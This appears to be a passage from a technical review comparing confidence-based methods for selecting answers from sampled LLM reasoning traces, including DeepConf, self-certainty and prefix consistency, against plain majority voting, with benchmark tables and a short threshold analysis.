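Self-certainty is more clearly useful for code generation, where majority voting doesn't help. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, best-of-N selection by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested, and its accuracy improved with more samples. With the larger model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, it also beat universal self-consistency, which asks the model to choose the response most consistent with the others.

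### DeepConf on a very small model

Li and colleagues used DeepConf and self-certainty as baselines to test their own decoding method. They ran the tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, using between two and eight traces per question. The table gives the results for eight traces per question.

| Method, eight traces | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, temperature 1 | 31.61 | 16.24 |
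| Majority voting, temperature 0.6 | 41.32 | 17.84 |
| DeepConf | 33.36 | 16.76 |
| Self-certainty | 32.22 | 14.68 |

On both benchmarks and at every sample count, DeepConf beat plain voting run at temperature 1 but lost to plain voting run at 0.6. The comparison at temperature 1 is probably fairer, because one matching score suggests that the confidence methods also used traces sampled at that temperature. With four traces on GSM8K, self-certainty and plain voting at temperature 1 both scored 25.32%.

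On that reading, DeepConf gained 1.8 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 and taking a plain majority vote gained 9.7 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MMLU-Pro. A confidence method tested at a poor sampling temperature can therefore look useful even when a better temperature would help more.

This is weak evidence about how DeepConf usually operates, because the test used 64-token windows and gave the filter only eight traces to choose from.

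### Regenerating the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues proposed a signal called prefix consistency, which doesn't use token probabilities. The method cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens and has the model write a new ending. If the new ending reaches the same answer, that answer gets more weight.

Prefix consistency was tested on the same five models and four benchmarks as the DeepConf scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, right answers recurred more often than wrong ones, by 7 to 60 percentage points. Prefix consistency also had the highest within-problem AUROC of the six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. Tail confidence did better in four, including GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT and AIME.

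The largest savings came from settings where well under half of the traces were right.

| Model and benchmark | Traces with the right answer | Right answers that recurred | Wrong answers that recurred | Tokens needed, compared with plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 34% | 66% | 22% | 5% |
| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 35% | 77% | 26% | 5% |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9% | 56% | 26% | 8% |

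The last column gives the number of tokens needed to achieve 99% of the improvement in accuracy that a plain majority vote over very many traces makes over a single trace. It measures savings in reaching majority voting's accuracy, not any gain beyond it. The median saving across all 20 combinations was a factor of 4.6. The counts include the new endings, which add roughly a quarter to each trace's token count.

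Iwase and colleagues also prove a result for problems with only two possible answers. Let $r_C$ be the share of right answers that recur and $r_W$ the share of wrong answers that do. If $r_C$ is higher, then with enough traces the right answer wins whenever its share of the traces exceeds

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With the rates in the first row of the table, that threshold would be 25%, compared with 50% for plain voting.

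But with only two answers, $r_C$ is unlikely to exceed $r_W$ on a problem where most traces are wrong. If the cut comes after a fixed number of tokens, the old and new endings are independent draws from the same starting point, so a change from right to wrong is as likely as the reverse. If 40 of 100 traces are right and ten change in each direction, 75% of right answers recur and 83% of wrong ones do. Cutting at 75% of the trace's length breaks this symmetry because the cut then depends on the original ending's length. Any advantage for right answers when they are in the minority would have to come from that dependence.

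Problems with more possible answers are more favourable. Suppose 40 traces are right, 45 share a wrong answer, and 15 give scattered wrong answers. After regeneration, 36 of the 40 right traces and 32 of the 45 traces with the shared wrong answer repeat their answers. Four other traces switch to the right answer and 13 switch to the shared wrong answer, so the totals stay at 40 and 45.

If the two endings give the same answer, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they disagree, each answer gets a smaller weight. Iwase and colleagues tried three values for this smaller weight.

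| Weight when the endings disagree | Right answer | Shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40 | 45 |
| 1/4 | 38 | 38.5 |
| 1/8 | 37 | 35.25 |

A weight of 1/2 gives the same result as a plain vote over all the old and new answers, because each answer then counts as half a vote. The right answer wins only with the smallest weight. Recurring is much like passing a filter, so the outcome depends on the survival condition described earlier. The published rates combine all wrong answers, including scattered ones that rarely recur, so they probably understate how often the most common wrong answer recurs.

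Prefix consistency is less useful when single traces are already accurate. Nemotron3-30B got 90.2% of its AIME 2025 traces right, and plain voting raised accuracy to 96.7%. Prefix consistency needed more tokens than plain voting to reach nearly the same accuracy there. It also became less informative on harder problems, because right answers recurred less often while the recurrence rate of wrong answers changed little.

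### The comparisons by method

All outcomes in the table are relative to majority voting.

| Source | Method | Traces per problem | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Weighting by mean confidence | 512 | Competition mathematics, science | Within 0.4 points in all 23 settings |
| Fu and colleagues | Top 10% by tail confidence | 512 | Same | Better in 16, equal in 1, worse in 6; average +1.5 points |
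| Fu and colleagues | Top 90% by tail confidence | 512 | Same | Average +0.3 points |
| Fu and colleagues | DeepConf-low with early stopping | Up to 512 | Same | 44% to 85% fewer tokens; less accurate in 7 of 23 |
| Althoubi | Seven weighted votes | 8 | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | None of 280 combinations better after correction |
| Kang and colleagues | Best-of-N by self-certainty | 8 to 64 | Mathematics, code reasoning | Worse in all eight comparisons |
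| Kang and colleagues | Borda voting, $p=1.2$ | 8 to 64 | Same | Better in seven of eight; average +0.4 points |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Weighting by P(True) | 10 | Four benchmarks | Matched a plain vote over 18.6 traces |
| Li and colleagues | DeepConf, 64-token windows | 2 to 8 | School mathematics, general knowledge | Better than voting at temperature 1, worse than at 0.6 |
| Mallappa | Filtering by confidence | 16 | School and competition mathematics | No consistent gain |
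| Iwase and colleagues | Prefix consistency | Pools of 64 or 128 | Competition mathematics, science | Similar accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens |
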